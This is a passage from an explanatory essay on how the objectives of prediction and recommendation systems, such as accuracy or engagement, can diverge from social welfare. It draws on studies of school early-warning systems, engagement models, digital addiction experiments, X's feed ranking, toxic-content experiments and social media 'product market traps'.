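# When a learning system's reward departs from social welfare, and what regulation and weighted objectives can do about it

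## Reward, welfare and the social planner

A learning system is software that learns from data how to predict, rank, price, recommend or answer. Its makers train it to increase a measured quantity, called its reward or objective, such as correct default forecasts for a lender's model, minutes watched for a video feed, or revenue for a pricing tool. The reward is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure. The makers choose it because they can count it and expect someone to benefit when it goes up. Often someone does, but the reward can also go up while the people affected become worse off, or while the benefits go to the people who needed them least.

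Welfare economics studies how to share out scarce resources so that people are as well off as possible. It has terms for the gap between a learning system's reward and social welfare, and some machine-learning researchers have begun to use them. One small example introduces most of these terms.

Suppose a state requires students to pass an exit exam to graduate from high school. A school has a hundred students and thirty places on a tutoring course. It trains a model on past students' records to predict who will fail without help, and it offers places to the students the model flags. The school judges the model by its accuracy, the share of students whose results it predicts correctly.

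### What accuracy leaves out

If ten of the hundred students would fail, a model that predicts a pass for everybody is right 90 times out of 100, and nobody gets tutoring. A second model flags all ten for tutoring, plus twenty students who would have passed anyway, so it is right only 80 times. Almost anyone running a school would want the second model despite its lower accuracy.

Part of the problem is that accuracy measures how many predictions are correct, regardless of whom they concern. Schools have had a similar problem without machine learning. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools after reforms that judged schools by how many students reached a proficiency standard. Reading and mathematics scores rose among students in the middle of the range but not among the weakest. This pattern would be expected if teachers concentrated on students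 near the passing line, where extra help is most likely to change the number who pass.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether people accept the help, so a model could identify every struggling student correctly and still do little for most of them. *The Inequity of Opt-in Educational Resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2025) reports that only 19% of students ever used the on-demand tutoring their school system offered, and that reminders sent only to students made no difference. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring*, which covers the same programme, reports that struggling students were half as likely to log on as higher-achieving students, even though the tutoring made students who used it more likely to pass all their courses.

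Students also differ in how much they gain from passing an exam. *On the Threshold* (Papay, Mantil and Murnane, 2022) used the records of 348,306 Massachusetts students who first took the state's exit exams between 2003 and 2007. It compared students who scored just above the pass mark in mathematics with students just below it, who had essentially the same skills. For low-income students, barely passing on the first attempt raised the chance of finishing high school by 3.3 percentage points and had no effect on four-year college degrees. For higher-income students, it had no effect on high-school graduation but raised the chance of earning a four-year degree by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 13%. These cohorts are old, and the figures describe the effect of passing rather than the effect of tutoring. Still, the same exam result benefited the two groups differently, and a measure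 of accuracy does not capture that difference.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, a real system much like the school's, gave middle-school students a risk score based on more than 40 facts about them and their schools. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the scores sorted students well. Nearly 97% of the students rated low-risk graduated on time, against 70% of those rated high-risk. The system's effect on graduation is much less clear. Comparing students on either side of a risk cut-off, the researchers estimate that being placed in the higher-risk group raised the chance of on-time graduation by 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the true effect may be zero. They suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a score into help. *Bridging Prediction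 and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that nobody systematically recorded how schools used the scores while the system ran, from 2012 to 2023.

More accurate predictions for a group do not guarantee that the group gets more of the help. In Wisconsin, the scores were more accurate for non-White students than for White students, but Perdomo and colleagues warn that the system could still have put White students ahead of non-White students who were equally at risk.

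### Social welfare as a formula

To put the missing pieces back, economists start with utility: how well off an outcome leaves one person, by that person's own considered judgement. Social welfare is a weighted average of everyone's utility:

$$W = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w(x)\cdot u(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the information the system has about a person, such as a student's grades and attendance. The outcome $y$ is what the system is meant to predict, which in the school's case is whether the student would fail without help. The utility of a person with those features and that outcome is $u(x,y)$, given the system's prediction and the school's response to it. The welfare weight $w(x)$ is how much that person's utility counts. The expected value $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole population, including students the school has not met yet.

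Utility is, at least in principle, a fact about the student, while the weight is a value judgement made by the social planner, a real or imagined decision-maker who chooses the weights and wants $W$ to be as high as possible. Suppose one tutoring place remains, and it would be worth 15 units of utility to one student and 10 to another, whose family is poorer. If both students have a weight of 1, the place goes to the first. If the planner raises the poorer student's weight to 2, the comparison becomes 15 against 20 and the place goes to the second, even though neither student's utility has changed.

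Accuracy is a special case of this formula. If $w(x)=1$ for everyone, and utility is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the average is the share of correct predictions. A school that maximises accuracy is therefore maximising a form of social welfare in which every person counts equally and a correct prediction is the only benefit anyone can receive.

The two models above show how much depends on that second assumption. Suppose that a correctly predicted pass is worth 1 to a student (no wasted afternoons), a correctly predicted failure is worth 20 (tutoring that the student needs), and a wrong prediction is worth nothing. The model that predicts a pass for everyone yields 90 units across 100 students, an average of 0.9. The model that flags thirty students yields 70 for the correctly predicted passes and 200 for the correctly predicted failures, an average of 2.7. The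 gap grows without limit as the value of a correctly predicted failure rises. Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions*, make the general point that maximising accuracy can give arbitrarily bad welfare. They treat accuracy as a scarce resource because no model is right about everybody, so choosing a model also means choosing who gets correct predictions.

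The choice of what to predict also reflects values. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) states that the outcome $y$ and the utility function together encode the planner's objective. A school that predicts who will fail has chosen to prioritize students by risk. It could instead predict who would pass with tutoring but fail without it. This would produce a different list of students, since some of those at highest risk may need far more than a tutoring course.

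### Efficiency, equity and the frontier between them

Efficiency is how much benefit a policy produces in total, and equity is how that benefit is distributed. With equal weights, $W$ measures efficiency alone. In the standard illustration, given in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), $W$ is the same whether half the people have a welfare of 1 and the other half have 0, or everyone has 0.5.

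A planner who cares about inequality can give larger weights to people who have less. The planner can also change the formula, for example by subtracting a penalty for the spread of utilities, multiplying utilities instead of adding them (which economists call Nash welfare), or considering only the worst-off person, an approach associated with the philosopher John Rawls. As *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* points out, a single person with zero utility makes both the product and the minimum zero, however well off everyone else is.

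The Pareto frontier is the set of options in which one goal cannot improve without some loss in another. Suppose a planner wants to raise both the average gain from tutoring and the gain for the poorest students, and has three plans to choose from. Plan A brings an average gain of 2.7 and a gain of 1 for the poorest students. Plan B brings 2.5 and 2, and Plan C brings 2.4 and 1.5. Plan C is off the frontier because B does better on both goals, so no sensible planner would pick it. The choice between A and B depends on the weight given to each goal, so calculation alone cannot settle it.

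Real systems may well fall short of the frontier. Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have chosen students using only information about their schools and districts, which would have cost less than using individual scores and had at least as much effect on graduation. If they are right, the state could have saved money without giving up any graduations.

### Who controls the reward

How far a system's reward departs from social welfare depends a good deal on whose reward it is. In the aligned setting, the reward equals social welfare. Government bodies and charities are the usual examples, since their purpose is to benefit the people they serve. In the misaligned setting, the reward is something else, typically revenue or engagement (measured use such as clicks, replies, watch time and session length).

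Suppose the school buys its tutoring from a company that earns money for every minute a student spends in its app. A model that maximises minutes will give more places to students who like the app and stay on it, and it will keep them there after they are ready for the exam. Some students will learn a lot in those minutes, so the misalignment is hard to detect from the reward alone, which rises whether or not students are learning.

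Public ownership does not ensure that reward matches social welfare, either. When the authorities began judging Chicago's public schools by the number of proficient students, the weakest students missed out on the gains.

In the aligned setting, the planner may also build the system, in which case it can write $W$ directly into the training. A regulator is a public body that cannot build the system but can set rules, charges or tests for those who do. For example, it might impose a floor on welfare or a limit on risk and let the company pursue its own reward within those constraints. Unlike the textbook planner, who knows everyone's utility, a regulator may struggle to find out what the system's reward is. It usually knows less than the company, which holds the data on who used the app, for how long and with what result.

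### Objections to welfare as a standard

Critics of the framework doubt that anyone can compare utilities between people. In the Massachusetts results, for example, it is hard to say whether a 3.3-point gain in high-school diplomas for low-income students is a larger benefit than a 2-point gain in college degrees for higher-income students. Earnings offer a common unit, and young adults with four-year degrees earn 62% more on average than those who stopped at high school, according to Papay and colleagues. But earnings are not utility, and an extra thousand dollars probably matters more to someone who has little.

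Asking people how much they would gain from a correct prediction is of little use. If larger claims bring better predictions, everyone will claim the maximum, and the planner will be back to equal weights. Sadi and colleagues instead run an auction before training the model. Participants bid for a correct prediction, the bids become the training weights, and anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it. Overbidding cannot help participants, because the extra amount either changes nothing or wins a prediction at a price above its worth to them. Most people pay nothing, since their predictions would have been correct without their bids. In experiments on US census data, at most 20 people paid. People who use the model after training never pay.

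The method deals with lying but not with the comparison between rich and poor. The researchers acknowledge that a family with little money cannot bid what tutoring is worth to it. They suggest subsidising payments or taking them in a form other than cash. Even that looks awkward for a public school, and a cash auction would bring back the inequality that welfare weights are meant to correct.

A second line of criticism concerns who chooses the weights. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites the classic results that any specific formula for social welfare requires value judgements and, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, that desirable properties of a collective choice procedure can conflict. Advocates of the welfare approach accept this but reply that every alternative also involves weights. A developer who maximises accuracy, for example, has set every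 weight to 1, usually without discussing it with anyone. Advocates also propose working backwards from an existing policy to the weights it implies, so that people can see and debate them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks accuracy is neutral, but it does not settle who should have the final say. For that, advocates point to social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision, as a complement to their approach.

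Weights may also fail because of how people respond to the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into a prediction can backfire, since final decision-makers who disagree with those preferences may ignore the prediction altogether. For example, a counsellor who suspects that risk scores have been adjusted to favour certain outcomes might stop looking at them.

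The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects to utility itself. His capabilities approach evaluates a society by what people are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are with what they get. A student who has learned to expect little may be content without a diploma, and a measure based on that student's own judgement will show no great loss. Tutoring offered at four o'clock is also of little use to a student who works then. Advocates of the welfare framework treat Sen's approach as complementary. For example, $u$ could measure whether a student ends up with a real chance of going to college. That seems workable, but the drawback is that the planner now decides what is good for the student as well as how much the student counts.

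Better predictions do not remove scarcity. A perfect forecast of which students will fail creates no additional tutoring places, and Wisconsin had accurate scores for a decade without clear evidence that they helped. Some machine-learning researchers would still leave these questions aside, either because they expect better data and methods to make predictions good enough eventually or because they think policymakers can deal with distribution afterwards.

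### Adding welfare to the reward

All of these objections would apply even to a planner with full control of the system, and a regulator dealing with a private company has less control. The regulator could, for example, require a weighted objective, a single score that is a weighted sum of accuracy and welfare. Sadi and colleagues tried an objective of this kind on the census data, simulating how much each person gains from a correct prediction. Welfare rose by up to 5% with relatively little loss of accuracy. In a second set-up, with larger differences in value between two groups, welfare rose by 23% and accuracy fell by 21%. The people with the most to gain got more correct predictions and the others got fewer.

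That is an improvement in efficiency. The welfare measure in these experiments counts everyone's utility equally, so a more even distribution does not in itself raise it, and the people who gain most from a correct prediction may not be the worst off. Would a regulator get fairer outcomes by requiring companies to maximise a weighted sum of accuracy and welfare, and if so, with which weights and by what means?

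## How maximising engagement can leave users worse off

Social media feeds, video sites and many phone apps are designed to maximise engagement. Companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, so they can profit from wasting users' time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use a model to argue that even a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy can leave them worse off, because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want.

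Economists call this inference revealed preference. It is often reasonable, but it fails when people do things they would rather not do. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

### A user with two selves

In the model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos, and two selves share control. With probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, the item just seen hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$ and has had enough with probability $1-q$. An item is worth $v$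 to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Every item also takes up time that would have been worth $W$ elsewhere.

Utility in this model is the reflective self's utility. A session starts with a wanted stretch, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average and brings a net gain of $v-W$ per item. Then comes an unwanted stretch, which lasts for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked. That is $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$ and gives nothing back. Adding the two stretches gives

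$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \text{net utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows what a typical session is worth. If the net utility would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose an item is worth 2 and the time it takes is worth 1 elsewhere ($v=2$, $W=1$).

| $p$ (impulsive self hooked) | $q$ (reflective self wants more) | Average session, in items | Net utility |
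|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14, if the user came | −4, so the user quits |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |

With $q$ at 0.8, the user wants about five items. As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions grow from 5 items to 6, 9 and then 10. Each change makes the user worse off, but the platform sees session length and not utility, so it concludes that each change pleased the user more than the last. Slightly past $p=5/6$, the user quits, with no earlier sign of this in the platform's data.

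This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ can vary, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with exactly zero utility. As long as a visit is worth something to the user, making the content slightly more moreish lengthens the visit without driving the user away. A platform that maximises session length therefore makes its content more moreish until the user would be just as well off never opening the app.

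The last row of the table shows the opposite case, in which the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer and the user gains from the extra time. Suppose a platform starts with $p=0.5$ and $q=0.8$ and later sees average sessions grow from 6 items to 10. The user's utility has fallen from 4 to 0 if $p$ has risen, but the same increase in session length comes with a doubling of utility to 8 if $q$ has risen instead.

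### When longer use is a good sign

Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose an item's value rises with its pull, so $v=2+p$. As $p$ increases from 0, the user's utility now rises at first, from 5 to about 6.5 at $p=0.55$, where sessions average just over 6 items. Beyond that point, the unwanted items reduce utility by more than the extra quality adds. A platform that maximises session length will keep raising $p$ until it is just above 0.9, where sessions average about 14.5 items and utility is zero again.

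Maximising engagement can leave users worse off even when they have perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. With $p=0$, five items worth 2 each give a net utility of 5. If the platform spreads the lesson over ten items worth 1.2 each, the user stays twice as long and gains only 2. The researchers prove that, in their model, engagement and user welfare conflict only when the most engaging content is either more moreish than the best content for users, or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item.

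But they also prove that if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users almost as much utility as they could get.

A platform can check in a few ways whether people stay because they value its content or because the content is moreish, meaning hard to stop consuming. It can survey people after their sessions. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, but they can show whether changes that lengthen sessions also make people more satisfied. The platform can also track how many people visit, since longer sessions combined with fewer visitors suggest that its content has become more moreish. And it can look at how people respond to design changes. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

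Requiring compulsory breaks in every feed could also help some users and harm others. Suppose one item in ten becomes a pause that takes as long as an ordinary item, has no value, does not tempt the user to continue and leaves the reflective self's appetite unchanged. In the table's feed with $p=0.8$ and $q=0.8$, this raises the user's utility from 1 to about 1.9. In the feed with $p=0.5$ and the same $q$, it lowers utility from 4 to about 3.6, because the user was mostly watching by choice and the pauses waste time.

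### Why engagement favours popular items

Engagement ranking can leave people worse off even if they have no trouble putting their phones down. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that shows a user two items at a time. A popular item is worth about the same to everyone, say 1 on average. A niche item is worth a great deal to a few users and −1 to the rest, so its average value is zero. The user takes the better of the two items or neither, and engagement is how often the user takes one.

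If both items shown are popular, the user takes one about 84% of the time. This includes users who would love the niche items, so recommending those items can add at most 16 percentage points to their engagement, however happy it makes them. Everyone else's engagement falls to about 76% when a niche item replaces one of the popular ones. Besbes and colleagues prove that if niche enthusiasts are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by never showing niche items. A platform that does this never learns which users are enthusiasts.

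The researchers compare this with a policy that begins by showing one item of each type. It switches to two popular items once the user's choices suggest that a taste for the niche type is less likely than it seemed at the start. For a platform that values only the present visit, this policy lowers engagement by 10.6% and raises users' total utility by 29.3%. For a patient platform, which values the next visit at 99% of this one, engagement falls by only 0.12% and utility rises by 53.4%, because the trial period is short compared with the years of better recommendations that follow.

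The finding that a patient platform loses little is more believable than the size of the users' gain. That gain depends heavily on the assumption that niche items are worth zero on average, which means that the rarer the enthusiasts are, the more each of them must gain. If one user in a hundred is an enthusiast, a niche item is worth 99 to that person, compared with 1 for a popular item. Nearly all the extra utility goes to that user, while the other 99 get a slightly worse feed during the trial. If everyone has the same welfare weight, this is a large improvement in efficiency, but not necessarily in equity. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a different spread of tastes, which the platform did not know in advance. In many of these, showing only popular items still reduced users' utility considerably while raising engagement very slightly.

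### How much use people would rather avoid

The best evidence on how moreish real apps are comes from an experiment in 2020. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override them on the spot. Using the limits was optional and unpaid, yet 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

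People who do exactly what they want have no reason to restrict themselves in advance. These participants also gave up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which is stronger evidence than survey complaints about phones.

A separate random draw decided who would receive $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The researchers take this persistence as a sign of habit, meaning that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. Habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave out of their model, makes matters worse because each unwanted session makes another more likely.

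Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimate that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. In *Digital addiction*, a later account of the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the effect at under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A feed tuned to the average user could therefore suit some people but lead others to spend much more time on it than they want.

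Most users still seem to be better off with social media than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or a little under 30 cents for each unwanted hour. Across American users, that comes to about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the annual benefit to American consumers from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. In the terms of the two-selves model, most users seem to be in the middle of the table, well short of the best row. The loss per hour looks small partly because the two approaches value unwanted time differently. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are worthless once the reflective self has had enough, but time someone would rather have spent elsewhere may still be worth almost as much as the alternative.

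The effects on well-being were modest too. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Most of the improvement came from better concentration, and happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The time limits produced a smaller rise that may be due to chance.

The 31% figure is probably more uncertain than it sounds. The experiment directly measured a 22-minute reduction from the limits, and getting from there to 48 minutes requires assumptions about how habits build up and fade. Participants had chosen to join a study of phone use, they joined early in the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which an ordinary phone menu does not do. On the other hand, reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increases the estimate, and short-form video has grown enormously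 since 2020.

### What X's ranking selects

A feed may also show users posts they don't want, even when they want to spend time on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, examined this on Twitter, now X, in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

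Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. But users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 SD higher, a much smaller difference than we would expect if time spent were a good guide to what people want. They rated political tweets from the ranked feed 0.18 SD lower than those from the chronological feed. They also judged the writers of the ranked political tweets to be angrier, by 0.75 SD, and felt angrier themselves, by 0.37 SD.

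Although the engagement ranking was built to predict what each person would respond to, users only slightly preferred it to a plain list of recent posts, and they preferred the plain list for political tweets. The ranked tweets made them a little happier (0.12 SD) as well as angrier. These results therefore do not show that engagement ranking is worse for users overall than no ranking at all. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study captured each feed at one point in time, so it does not show how people would feel after a year of using either one.

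*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used a different measure of what people want. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes caring, tradition and preserving nature. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in the posts. For each user, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists of values are in the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

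Users' values were fairly similar to those in posts from accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that X's ranking promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A repeat of the study found a similar correlation for Democrats and a very slightly positive one for Republicans. Together, the two results for Republicans suggest no clear relationship.

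Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Among Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative (−0.07). According to code Twitter published in 2023, the ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If so, a user who argues with a post will get more posts to argue with.

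This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The analysis of personal engagement rests on 961 actions by 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Nobody has yet tested the mechanism by experiment. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a news article about the study, goes further and describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. A mismatch in values also does not necessarily mean a loss of utility, since someone who cares deeply about nature may be glad to see a post about taxes.

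### Where personalised ranking helps

The evidence from online shopping is more favourable. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, studied a large randomised experiment in which an online retailer replaced a uniform bestseller list with personalised rankings. Shoppers searched and bought more. The researchers inferred the retailer's objective from the rankings and found that it gave some weight to profit. Even so, the personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to shoppers and what they pay for it. In a study of hotel bookings, Kaye also finds that personalisation benefits consumers, provided that hotels do not change their prices in response.

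A system can therefore leave users better off than a cruder one would, even if its reward differs from their welfare. The retailer's ranking moved people away from the bestsellers and towards things that suited them, which Besbes and colleagues' always-popular feed fails to do. However, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the experiment's gains were uneven.

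The retail result may not carry over well to feeds. Buying something costs money and usually takes a moment's thought, which gives the reflective self a chance to step in, whereas the next video is free and may start by itself. Using the result against Kleinberg and colleagues is also somewhat circular, because Donnelly and colleagues estimate surplus from what shoppers searched for and bought, and the two-selves model questions such revealed preferences. Inferring benefit from choices is probably a fair approximation for purchases, but for feeds it would assume away the possibility that users choose things that leave them worse off.

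The retailer may also have had good commercial reasons to treat its customers well. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that rankings built around consumers can help a company keep customers and grow in the long run. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large content platforms agreed at a workshop that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. A company that rewards its system for people coming back next year, rather than for minutes watched tonight, may find its interests closer to those of its users. This alignment is limited in the two-selves model, where even a user who gets almost nothing from each visit keeps coming back.

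### Trouble with asking people what they want

If users' behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, a platform could rank posts by what they say they want. Economists have traditionally distrusted such answers because people may say what sounds respectable and then act differently. The time-limit experiment avoids this problem because its participants gave up real money to restrict themselves, but a platform cannot run such an experiment for every post.

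Even sincere answers don't settle which of a person's preferences should count. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports that people were less likely to choose recommendations matched to what they ideally wanted than ones matched to what they actually wanted, and enjoyed them less. Yet they felt that the time was better spent, and they were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. The ideal recommendations were better if utility is a person's considered judgement, but someone who thinks that pleasure in the moment is what matters could conclude the opposite.

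What people want on reflection may also make their feeds narrower. Epstein's team built a tool to re-rank posts by users' stated values, which Epstein thinks could produce feeds that do little more than echo personal tastes. Milli and colleagues found signs of this when they re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. There may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote, since there were only about twenty tweets to choose from and half had been picked for engagement. But readers evidently approved of some of the hostility, and the people it targeted had no say in the ranking.

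## Costs that fall on others: hostility, collective use and learned prices

A feed could give every user what they want on reflection and still lower social welfare. Suppose a post that mocks a classmate amuses ten readers, who each gain 1 unit of utility, while the classmate loses 15. If everyone has the same weight, social welfare falls by 5, but a system that scores its readers' satisfaction will count a gain of 10 and show more posts like it. Economists call the classmate's loss an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those making the choice. Asking the readers better questions would not add this loss to the reward, because the classmate bears it and they don't.

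### Hostile posts

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether platforms profit from hostility, since the platforms control what people see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, avoided this problem with a browser extension, which 742 people installed in the summer of 2022. For about half of them, chosen at random, the extension hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. A post counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that more than three people in ten would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

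The extension hid 7% of the posts and comments these users would have seen, and they used the platforms less. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 SD. Time on Facebook fell by 9%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and users saw 27% fewer advertisements there. These changes are small, and the researchers put the lost advertising revenue at only about $440 across all users. But a system that ranks posts by predicted engagement can favour hostile posts even when the difference in engagement is small.

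When the extension hid toxic posts from users' feeds, the posts and comments they wrote became 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension didn't alter them. So when a platform shows someone a hostile post, that person is likely to be more hostile to others later, and engagement doesn't measure this harm. A platform also has a commercial reason not to remove toxic posts if other platforms don't, because these users spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other websites, mostly other social media such as Reddit.

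It is less clear that the readers themselves are worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Participants also said how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in future. There were signs that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They did not want more for a merely profane post, which they found more entertaining than a cleaner version.

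A later experiment found that hiding toxic posts made readers feel worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six weeks. Among those whose toxic posts the extension hid, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD and loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding the same share of posts at random had no such effect, which suggests that the harm came from losing the toxic posts and not just from the disruption of the feed. The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from their peers, and most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. The researchers think people often learn what their friends and allies care about from hostile posts, and feel lonelier without those posts.

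This result is surprising and comes from a fairly small sample, so it would be good to see it repeated. If it holds up, the externality is harder to deal with. A platform that served its users' considered interests would remove toxic posts if they harmed everyone who read them, but if readers find company in those posts, only someone who also counts the harm to the targets has a reason to act. Neither experiment measured that harm. Other research links online hate speech to violence against minorities, and the victims need not be users of the platform. The 2026 team suggests labelling toxic posts instead of hiding them, and moderating posts from peers more lightly than those from influencers and institutions. That would help readers but do less for the targets.

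Abandoning personalised ranking is a blunt alternative. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, Kalra (2025) showed some of them random posts instead of personalised ones. Their exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, but they used the app 35% less. Some of that lost use was probably valuable to them, since a random feed doesn't match people with posts they like.

### Political opinions

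Ranking can also change people's political views, which matters to everyone living under the government they help choose. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) ran an experiment with 4,965 American users of X in summer 2023. At the start, 76% were using the default algorithmic feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

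Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who were switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching had no detectable effect on party allegiance, hostility towards the other party or well-being.

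Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in a chronological feed too. This may be why an earlier study, which switched the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram, found no change in political attitudes.

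The explanation is plausible, but the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment began, so they may differ in ways nobody measured. Adjusting for age, education and other known characteristics did not change the result. The finding also covers only one platform in one summer, and the shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

Whether the shift was a loss to society depends on one's politics, and a feed that moved people to the left would raise the same problem. People who have never used X may live with the consequences, but optimizing for engagement gives their utility no weight. A survey of users' well-being would have shown no harm. The result also suggests that a right to switch the algorithm off, while useful for other reasons, may do little to reverse such effects.

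### Platforms that users wish did not exist

Some people use a platform only because everyone around them does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) define a product market trap as a situation in which active users of a product would prefer it not to exist. They tested for such traps in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students.

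The researchers first asked students who used each platform how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The students knew that the researchers would later draw an amount at random and make the offer only to people whose answers implied they would accept it, so a student who exaggerated could miss an offer worth taking. The team's policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. When they heard that the other participants at their university would also be asked to deactivate, the amounts fell to $39 and $37.

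The researchers then asked about a deactivation that covered every participant at the university, including the student answering. The average TikTok user was now willing to pay $24 to make it happen, and the average Instagram user $6. Including students who did not use the platforms raised these figures to $43 and $9.

The average user would demand $55 to quit TikTok alone but would also pay $24 for everyone on campus to quit. Both can be true because using TikTok is worse for that user than a campus without it, and quitting alone is worse still. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0, using it along with everyone else is worth −$24, and quitting alone is worth $55 less, or −$79. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$6 for using it and −$53 for quitting alone.

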